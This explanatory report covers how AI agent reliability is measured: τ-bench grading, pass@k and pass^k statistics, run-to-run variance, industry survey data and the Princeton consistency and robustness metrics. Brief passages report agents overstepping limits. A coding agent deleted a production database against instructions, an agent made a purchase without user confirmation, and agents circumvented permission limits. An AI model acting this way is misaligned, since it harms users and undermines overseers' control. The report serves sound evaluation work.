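# Measuring the reliability of deployed AI agents: metrics, proxies and decisions about autonomy

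## How organisations test agents before and after release

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change an outside system such as an order database, a code repository or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can look up an order, compare it with the returns policy, ask the customer for a missing detail and issue a refund. Companies use agents to answer customers, change software and handle internal paperwork. Each company has to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, meaning how much it may do before a person must review or approve its work. Companies usually base this decision on test scores from before release and metrics from real use afterwards.

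Both kinds of number mostly measure average success. Reliability also covers how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, and how bad its failures are. Two agents can each succeed nine times in ten, but one may fail by asking a needless question and the other by paying the wrong customer.

In this invented example, an online retailer runs a refund agent that receives 10,000 requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and either refuses or proposes a refund. A member of staff approves each refund before the retailer pays it. Approval takes staff time and keeps customers waiting, so management asks whether the retailer can drop this step. At this volume, an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong decisions a day.

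### Why an agent is harder to test than an ordinary program

Most conventional software gives the same output for the same input. A tester writes down an input and the expected output, and a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or the data behind it.

An agent takes many steps, and a mistake at one step affects the next. If a customer has two orders and the refund agent picks the wrong one, it may then apply the policy correctly to the wrong item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes such mistakes as propagating and compounding over a run.

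An agent also changes the systems it works in, so testers need to run it in a copy of those systems and reset the copy before each attempt. They then have to check what changed in the copy, because the agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells the customer that it has booked a flight, but testers judge the result by whether the reservation exists in the database.

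An agent's behaviour can also vary between attempts. A language model samples its output from probabilities, so two attempts from the same starting point can differ in wording, tool calls and result. The same agent might succeed on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another, and a tester would learn very little from a single attempt at the second.

### The parts of a test, as τ-bench defines them

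*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around returns and flight bookings, shows how testers handle these difficulties in practice and supplies most of the vocabulary. The agent was given a set of tools, a written company policy and a customer to talk to. A second language model, GPT-4, played the customer from a script that the agent could not see. The retail part has 115 tasks, with 500 invented users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

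A task is a piece of work with a starting state and a criterion for success. In one retail task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her script tells her to choose whichever option saves more money and to ask how much each would save. To succeed, the agent must process only the bottle's return, which saves her $54.04, and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

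One attempt by an agent at a task is a run, which many authors call a trial. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in a run is its trajectory. Around the model sits the harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and carries each tool result back to it for the next step. A score always belongs to a model and a harness together, as Anthropic points out, and a retailer that changes either of them has a different agent to test. (The separate software that administers the tests and collects the scores is an evaluation harness.)

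Whatever decides if a run succeeded is the grader. In τ-bench it is a short piece of code with two checks. The first compares the final database with a reference database that contains the one correct outcome. The second looks for the required facts, here the two amounts, in the agent's messages to the customer. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score for the run is their product:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

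A run therefore passes only if both checks pass. The agent can use any wording and look up anything, as long as it makes the right change to the database and no other. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, had a pass rate of about 61% on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its chance of passing the same retail task eight times out of eight (a measure called pass^8) was only about 25%. Models have improved a great deal since then.

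Comparing databases makes grading fast and keeps the grader's opinion out of it, but it requires every task to have exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer script, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the script until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task that the model seldom or never passed, but some of the reference answers still turned out to be wrong.

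Even when the reference is correct, the paper acknowledges that a pass may be necessary for a good run but not sufficient. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips the question and files the right return still leaves the database in exactly the expected state, so it passes. This matters to a retailer because an agent that acts without asking will sooner or later do something the customer would have refused.

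### Code, models and people as graders

A grader can be code, a language model or a person. Code is cheap to run, fast and repeatable, but it tends to reject good solutions that its author did not foresee. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task as written in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline policy and used it to get the customer a better result.

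A model judge is a language model that grades an agent's trajectory or result against written criteria. It can assess open-ended answers and qualities such as tone. It costs more than grading with code, may grade the same run differently each time, and needs checking against human grades before anyone relies on it. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive, and they make errors, as model judges do.

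Teams often use several graders on one task. In an example from Anthropic, a frustrated customer asks an agent for a refund. Code checks that the system shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks from the trajectory that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A model then grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answers on the policy it had looked up. The team can require a pass on every check or add up weighted scores. With weighted scores, a warm and clear conversation could offset a missing identity check unless the team makes that check mandatory.

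### Testing before release and measuring afterwards

Offline evaluation means testing an agent on prepared tasks before release. The team controls the starting state, can repeat a task as often as it likes and harms no customer when the agent fails. However, the test contains only situations that somebody thought to write down. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on such tests and found that they covered cost, safety and robustness least. These are among the main concerns of a company about to give an agent access to payments.

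Live evaluation measures an agent on real traffic after release. It covers customers' own requests, including misspellings, half-remembered order numbers and occasional fraud. A real request has no reference database to check the result against, so the team has to infer success from staff decisions, customers' next actions or a model judge's assessment of the trajectory. The team can also run an A/B test, sending a random part of the traffic to a new version of the agent and comparing outcomes between the groups.

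Many organisations test agents only before release or only after it, and a fair number do neither. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells tools for building and testing agents, drew 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025. Of the respondents' organisations, 52.4% used offline evaluation and 37.3% used live evaluation. Among those with agents in production, 44.8% used live evaluation, 22.8% did no evaluation, and 94% had some way of observing what their agents did. Logs of agent runs help engineers diagnose known failures, but someone has to grade the runs before the logs can be used to calculate a failure rate.

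### What teams with deployed agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of practice. It first appeared in December 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots serving real users. They also surveyed people who build agents online and received 306 valid responses. The main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each percentage is based on fewer than 86 answers.

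| Finding for deployed agents | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A model judge grades outputs | 52% | the same 31 |
| Rule-based checks grade outputs | 42% | the same 31 |
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | the same 60 |
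| Core technical performance, including reliability, is the top challenge | 38% | 29 survey respondents |
| Team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 case studies |

Because respondents could name several evaluation methods, the 74% figure shows only that 23 of them said their team uses human checking. It does not show that human checking is their main method, as the paper's abstract says. Sixteen respondents named model judges and 13 named rule-based checks, a gap too small to rank the two. The paper gives the step limit as both "at most 10" and "fewer than 10".

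A benchmark set here means a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had none and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the five that built one, one started from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and the other four used existing test cases, logs and support tickets. Interviewees described practical obstacles to building a benchmark set. In regulated fields no public data exist, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A team that builds communication agents for many clients found that each client had its own tools and local dialogue, so no single test would fit them all.

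Pan and colleagues found that every interviewed team that used model judges paired them with people. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and the team sends an expert the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal cases where the judge was confident but wrong, which no one would otherwise review.

Feedback on correctness often arrives late. It comes faster for coding agents, because a program can be compiled and tested within minutes. One interviewed team, whose agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, learns of a bad submission only when a payment fails to arrive or a patient's approval is delayed. By then the agent may have repeated the mistake many times. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain some days later, but a customer who wrongly receives one has little reason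 to report it.

Since these teams cannot measure reliability well, they limit the damage a failure can cause. Sixteen of the 20 use structured workflows, in which engineers fix the sequence of subtasks in advance and the agent works within each one. Six restrict their agents to read-only access. One such agent investigates outages and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three run agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. One code-migration agent makes and tests its changes in the copy, and the changes reach the real code only after software has verified them. One team put its own layer of functions between the agent and the production tools. Another gives the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reports that agents can still get around the limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

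These findings may not hold beyond the sample. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and then recruited more widely. They advertised the survey on social media and at events and an online course connected with the University of California, Berkeley. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and some companies could not take part because of their own policies. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the sample were random, with only 31 respondents the 74% figure would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way.

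The study is also limited in what it can show about success, because it covers agents that reached users and has no comparison group of agents that companies launched and withdrew. Short workflows and human checks are common among the surviving agents and may well be why they survived, but abandoned projects could have used the same precautions.

### What changed in 2026

A later survey updates part of this picture, though it asked different questions. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, a joint project with the investment firm Amplify Partners and the software company Vercel, collected 1,053 responses between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Among respondents who use agents, 10% give them read-only access, 65% let them write data with a person in the loop and 25% allow full autonomy. The share granting write access was therefore 90%, up from 52% a year earlier. Yaron (2026),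 the Amplify partner who runs the survey, gives slightly different totals in the talk *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (1,048 respondents, 89% with write access) and says the results describe the respondents and not the industry. Each year's survey also draws a new sample, so the rise does not track the same teams.

Organisations appear to have given agents permissions faster than they developed ways to test them. Human approval remained the most common control, at 73%, followed by access restrictions at 60%. According to Yaron, the most common evaluation method was still informal review, which means looking at a few outputs and forming an impression. When respondents picked up to three things they monitor most closely in production, 56% chose quality or task success, 48% chose cost and only 15% chose safety or policy violations. A refund that breaks the returns policy would score well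 on several of the more popular measures, because the tool call succeeds, the cost is normal and the customer is pleased.

Agents that pass a company's internal tests can still fail its customers. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (July 2026) reported that half of 157 surveyed enterprises had shipped an agent that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer, and that only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. A single failure is enough to put a company in that half, so the figure does not measure how often agents fail, but it does show that such failures are common among the companies surveyed.

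Confidence in dropping human review may have slipped since. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares two waves of the same outlet's survey. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share who said they already let certain production changes go through on automated evaluation alone, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. (The outlet's July article reported two-thirds, probably because it counted all 157 enterprises.) Two waves a month apart are weak evidence of a trend, and the answers combine current practice with plans.

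Individual deployments still look much like those of 2025. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at the utility Duke Energy that coordinate engineering simulations to plan the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

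The invented retailer belongs with the 65% whose agents write data under human control, and its management wants to join the 25%. Staff approval currently stops wrong refunds before the money leaves and produces a human grade for every refund the agent proposes. Without it, the retailer would lose its best source of live data just as errors began to cost money. Staff see only these proposals, so the existing record already omits customers whom the agent wrongly turns away.

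## Success over repeated runs and different tasks

Suppose the retailer's engineers run a refund agent once on each of their test tasks and it passes 80% of them. They still cannot tell whether the agent would treat the same request the same way twice, or whether it would score 80% again on other tasks or on a second run of the same ones. To find out, they have to run each task several times and keep the results for each task separate.

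### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

Assume that an agent passes a given task with a fixed probability ρ and that each run is independent of the others. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the average of ρ over all tasks. Two other measures describe what happens over *k* runs at the same task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − ρ)^*k*.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, ρ^*k*.

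Testers calculate each measure for each task and then average over the tasks. The two measures can differ greatly. On a task that an agent passes with probability 0.8, pass@8 is above 99.99% and pass^8 is about 17%.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, and it suits products that can try several times and recognise a good result. A coding agent can write five versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes. The extra attempts take time and money but do no other harm. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right every time. Pass^k suits the refund agent, because a second attempt does not bring back money the first one sent to the wrong person. With pass@8, a task would count as a success even if the agent paid the wrong customer seven times and the right one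 once.

The ordinary pass rate still matters to the retailer because each customer gets one run. When measured on representative tasks, it estimates the share of customers the agent serves correctly. Pass^k shows whether the agent can repeat its successes.

### Why ten runs say little about eight in a row

To estimate these measures for one task, the engineers run it *n* times and count *c* successes. The unbiased estimators, which equal the true values on average over many repetitions of the test, are:

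pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula gives the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Both need at least *k* runs per task.

Suppose the agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and only one includes no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2%. Using the observed rate of 0.8 as ρ in ρ^8 instead gives about 17%.

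The gap arises because the second method can count the same successful run more than once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this amounts to drawing from the observed runs with replacement, which is not the same as making new runs. The resulting estimate is too high on average, because a lucky 10 out of 10 raises it far more than an unlucky 6 out of 10 lowers it. If the true probability of success is 0.8, pass^8 is 17%, but the second method gives an average of about 29% over many tests of ten runs.

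The unbiased estimator averages 17% in this case, but with ten runs any single estimate can only be 0% (seven successes or fewer), 2%, 20% or 100%. The engineers therefore cannot learn much about pass^8 on a single task from ten runs, but they can get a useful figure by averaging the estimates over many tasks.

### How the same pass rate can hide different agents

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and with probability 0.8 on the other 25%. Its pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. For the retailer, the harder tasks might be orders with several items and a discount code, and the easier ones might be simple returns.

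Pass^2, the chance that the agent succeeds on both of two runs at the same task, is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19. Squaring the average success rate of 0.35 gives about 0.12, which is the chance that the agent succeeds on two tasks drawn separately at random. Pass^2 is higher because an agent that has just passed a task was probably working on an easy one, so it is more likely to pass again.

| *k* | pass@k for this mix | pass^k for this mix | 0.35^*k* |
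|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 87% | 4% | 0.02% |

Real results show the same pattern. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues measured a pass rate of 61% for GPT-4o and a pass^8 of 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the agent, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. It must therefore have passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely or never.

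If an agent's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request, and a retailer's software can recognise those requests in advance, the retailer can send them to staff. It could not do this with an agent that failed 39% of the time on every kind of request, even though the pass rate would be the same.

### How far a benchmark score can be off

A benchmark score depends partly on luck, both in which tasks the testers chose and in how the runs on those tasks turned out. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two with a result they credit to a 2024 paper by Evan Miller.

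Take *M* tasks, drawn independently from all the tasks that matter, and run each one *n* times. For a task with success probability ρ, the observed pass rate has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/*n*, which shrinks as the testers add runs. The probabilities themselves also differ from task to task, with a variance of τ². The observed rate for a randomly drawn task therefore has a variance equal to τ² plus the average of ρ(1 − ρ)/*n*. Averaging over *M* independent tasks divides the total by *M*:

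Var(score) = [τ² + E(ρ(1 − ρ))/*n*] / *M*

E is the average over tasks. In the example above, τ² is 0.0675, which equals pass^2 (0.19) minus the squared pass rate (0.1225). The average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.16, because ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.16 whether ρ is 0.2 or 0.8. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the true value lies within about two standard errors of the score in 95% of tests.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
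|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |

With 100 tasks, the error cannot fall below 2.6 points, however many times each task is run. Running 500 different tasks once each gives a more precise average than running 100 tasks five times each, or even indefinitely. Repeated runs are still needed to estimate pass^k and to find which tasks the agent handles unpredictably.

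A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. They also warn that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow for small test sets.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of real work. If they are not, adding more runs or more tasks of the same kind will not correct the error. If half of the retailer's real requests were of the easier kind, instead of a quarter, the agent's pass rate in use would be 50%, but a larger test with the old mix would still give about 35%, with less uncertainty.

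### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from public code repositories that uses unit tests to check each fix. They ran three openly available models in two harnesses at two sampling settings. They tested each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

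The gap between the best and worst of ten scores is larger than the typical gap between two scores. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two tests of an unchanged agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and many published improvements are about that size.

These figures also measure only the variation between runs, since every run used the same 500 tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger population, the variance formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run and about 1.5 points for the average of unlimited runs.

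Scores varied about as much after random sampling was turned off. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of one), but small rounding differences and the way servers group requests can still change the choice. DeepSWE-preview's pass rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

Small differences early in a run can lead to opposite results. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and inserted new code in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, although the testers reset the software to an identical state each time.

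*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls in repeated runs to find where the runs start to differ, which final scores do not show. Six models each attempted 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Between runs, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments passed to the tools had an average match of 0.69. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

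Yagubyan also found that agents succeeded more often when they called tools in a consistent order. Combinations of model and task with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. He proposes consistency of tool order as a measure of reliability that doesn't require known correct answers. However, his grader required the agent to have called all the necessary tools, so an agent that sometimes skips one scores lower on both consistency and success. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the grading method. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,140 runs, because all six models worked on the same 19 tasks.

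Variation in arguments was not clearly linked to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. This may be true of search terms and date formats, but the arguments for a refund include the order number and the amount, which a retailer should want to be identical in every run of the same task.

### Whether reliability collapses on longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, every added step reduces the chance of completing the task by the same factor. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that reliability falls faster than this, and call the decline "super-linear". Their study covers 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by how long they would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving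 23,392 completed runs.

Success did fall on longer tasks, but the averages do not support the stronger claim:

| Time a person would need | Mean pass rate, ten models |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The decline slows from one group to the next and then stops. Khanal and colleagues compare the results with a baseline that squares a model's success rate on short tasks for medium tasks and raises it to the fourth power for long ones. They give two examples of results below this baseline, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones. Across all ten models, the same calculation puts six below the baseline on medium tasks, one of them by a fraction of a point, but eight above it on long tasks, including Mistral Nemo. These figures are pass rates, although the paper defines its reliability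 curve in terms of pass^k.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Scores that give credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

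Khanal and colleagues also report that results vary more on long tasks than on short ones for the strongest models, and less for the weakest. They treat high variance as a sign of capability, but this pattern follows largely from arithmetic. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the pass rate *p* is 50%. Variance therefore rises when a model's pass rate drops from 91% to 73%, and falls when it drops from 18% to 5%. The pass rates alone reproduce most of the reported ratios fairly closely.

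The study does give a good reason to test an agent on tasks of the same length as those it will do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest, they scored 54.5% and 34.3%, a gap well beyond the margin of error.

### Noise from the test environment

Scores also depend on the computers that run the tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that varied the memory and processing power available to the agent but kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of runs when the benchmark's recommended resources were a strict limit, and 0.5% when there was no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

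Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1% without a detectable change in success, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4 points. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run heavy test suites, so some tasks became easier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

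Infrastructure can also affect which tasks are scored. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. The other 23 could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points. In a trial run for their study, Khanal and colleagues found that models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones. Leaving out these hardest tasks raised the models' apparent pass rates by up to 15%.

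Testers should report how many planned runs finished and count infrastructure failures separately from the agent's own. A retailer estimating what customers will experience should still include both, because a customer whose refund request times out does not get the refund, whatever the cause.

### When one version is better than another

Suppose the retailer's engineers change the agent's instructions and test the old and new versions once each on the same 200 tasks. The old version passes 160 (80%) and the new one passes 170 (85%). If the engineers treat the results as two separate samples, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

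Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the engineers can compare them task by task. McNemar's test, the standard method for this, ignores tasks on which both versions passed or both failed. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out, it uses the number *b* that only the first version passed and the number *c* that only the second passed:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

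If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. When the versions differ on only a few tasks, it is safer to calculate the exact probability that a fair coin would split those tasks at least this unevenly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 items differ.

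The same 5-point gain can then be convincing or not:

| | Only old version passed | Only new version passed | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks changed | 4 | 14 | about 3% |
| Many tasks changed | 20 | 30 | about 20% |

In the first case, the new version fixes many tasks and breaks few. In the second, some tasks change from failure to success and others from success to failure, as they would if the engineers had run the old version again.

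A difference between two agents' published success rates may not be statistically significant. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that was not significant under McNemar's test. GPT-5.2, at 10.6%, was clearly behind Opus. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that graders accepted 21.4% of one agent's answers and 9.5% of those from each of two others. That larger gap was also not significant on the 70 prompts for which all three agents had graded answers.

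With several runs per task, the engineers can subtract the old version's pass rate from the new one's on each task and average the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Tasks that are hard for both versions no longer add noise, so extra runs help more than they do with a single score. Suppose a change adds 5 points to the success probability of every task in the earlier mix. With 100 tasks and five runs each, the standard error is about 4.5 points if the engineers use different tasks for each version and 2.6 if they use the same ones. With 20 runs on the same tasks, it falls to 1.3, and the gain becomes clear. A change that helps some tasks and harms others would add uncertainty that only more tasks could reduce.

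Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times testers need to repeat the whole benchmark for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. At the median variation, they need two repetitions to detect a gain of 5 points, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of repetitions. These figures are for improvement on the same 500 tasks, which may not carry over to other work.

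Milletarì and Kundu's own comparison has the same limit. They tested a model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after extra training. In banking support, the pass rate rose by 14.5 points, with a reported standard error of 1.2. Variation between runs alone would produce an error of about that size, so it applies to the improvement on those 104 tasks and understates the uncertainty for banking requests in general. Performance also got worse on 28 tasks while improving on 69, which the average doesn't show. A retailer should read the trajectories of the tasks that got worse before it releases a new version, because a small drop in performance on high-value refunds could lose more money than a large gain on simple questions saves.

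Before comparing versions, the engineers should decide on the tasks, the number of runs and the smallest improvement that would matter. They should also alternate runs of the two versions on the same machines, so that any slowdown affects both equally. If they test 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck, and they will need fresh tasks to measure the version fairly. Even if one version clearly wins on 200 tasks, the engineers will have learned little about an error that occurs once in 5,000 requests, which would happen twice a day at the retailer's volume.

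## Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failure

A pass rate measures how often an agent succeeds, and pass^k measures whether it can repeat its successes. Neither measures how the agent responds when a customer rewords a request, whether its confidence gives any warning of a mistake, or how serious its mistakes are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes twelve metrics for these properties and reports results for 15 models. The paper was released in February 2026, and a revised version was presented at ICML.

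The paper opens with agents that seemed capable in internal tests but failed in use. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite being instructed not to. OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making do not describe reliability with a single average. Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns in the standards of all these industries:

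- Consistency means that a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically.
- Robustness means that performance declines gradually when conditions get worse. Aircraft equipment has to pass tests in extreme temperatures and vibration, and a car-safety standard covers hazards that arise from the limits of a sensor even when every part works as designed.
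- Predictability means that operators can foresee failures. Nuclear risk studies model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do limited harm. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents meet none of these requirements, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route and may receive requests that nobody foresaw. They offer their metrics as a first step towards calculating this probability. A retailer that logs 10,000 similar requests a day and can define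 a wrong refund is already closer to being able to calculate it than the maker of a general assistant.

### Consistency and the routing rule

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs at a task end the same way. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs at task *t* that succeed and *T* is the number of tasks, then:

*C*(outcome) = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

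Suppose the retailer compares two refund agents that both handle 80% of requests correctly. Agent A always fails on the same types of request, such as orders with a discount code, and always succeeds on the rest, so every *p*ₜ is 0 or 1 and the agent's outcome consistency is 1. Agent B fails on any request with probability 0.2, so every *p*ₜ is 0.8 and the agent's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

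Agent A's failures are concentrated in requests with a discount code, which software can recognise, so the retailer can route those 2,000 requests a day to staff. The agent handles the other 8,000 correctly. Under the same routing rule, agent B would still make about 1,600 mistakes a day. Outcome consistency alone does not show which types of request an agent fails on.

Agent B needs a different safeguard. The retailer could run it twice on each request before paying and send disagreements to staff. If each decision is a simple yes or no and the runs are independent, both runs are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time. Staff would review 3,200 requests a day, and 400 wrong decisions a day would go through. Running agent A twice would not expose its mistakes, because it repeats them.

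These values of 1 and 0.36 assume many runs per task. With five runs, as in the Princeton study, agent B would score about 0.49 on average, because some tasks pass five times out of five by luck. The preprint's formula also had an error that gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, explains the correction. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Because of the error, those figures are not comparable with the later scores.

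Two further metrics compare the trajectories of repeated runs. One measures how similar the mix of actions is, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. If the refund agent looks up the purchase, reads the policy and pays in one run, but swaps the first two steps in another, the mix of actions scores 1 and their order scores 0.33.

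The last consistency metric measures how much resources such as cost and time vary between runs. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages these ratios and applies exp(−*x*) to the average. If the average ratio is 0.25, the score is 0.78. A company that pays for each model call needs this figure for its budget, even if every run succeeds.

### Robustness to faults, formats and wording

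All three robustness metrics divide the pass rate under changed conditions by the normal pass rate:

*R* = min(changed pass rate / normal pass rate, 1)

An agent whose pass rate drops from 80% to 72% under changed conditions scores 0.9, and so does one whose pass rate drops from 20% to 18%, so reports should give the normal pass rate alongside the ratio. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions.

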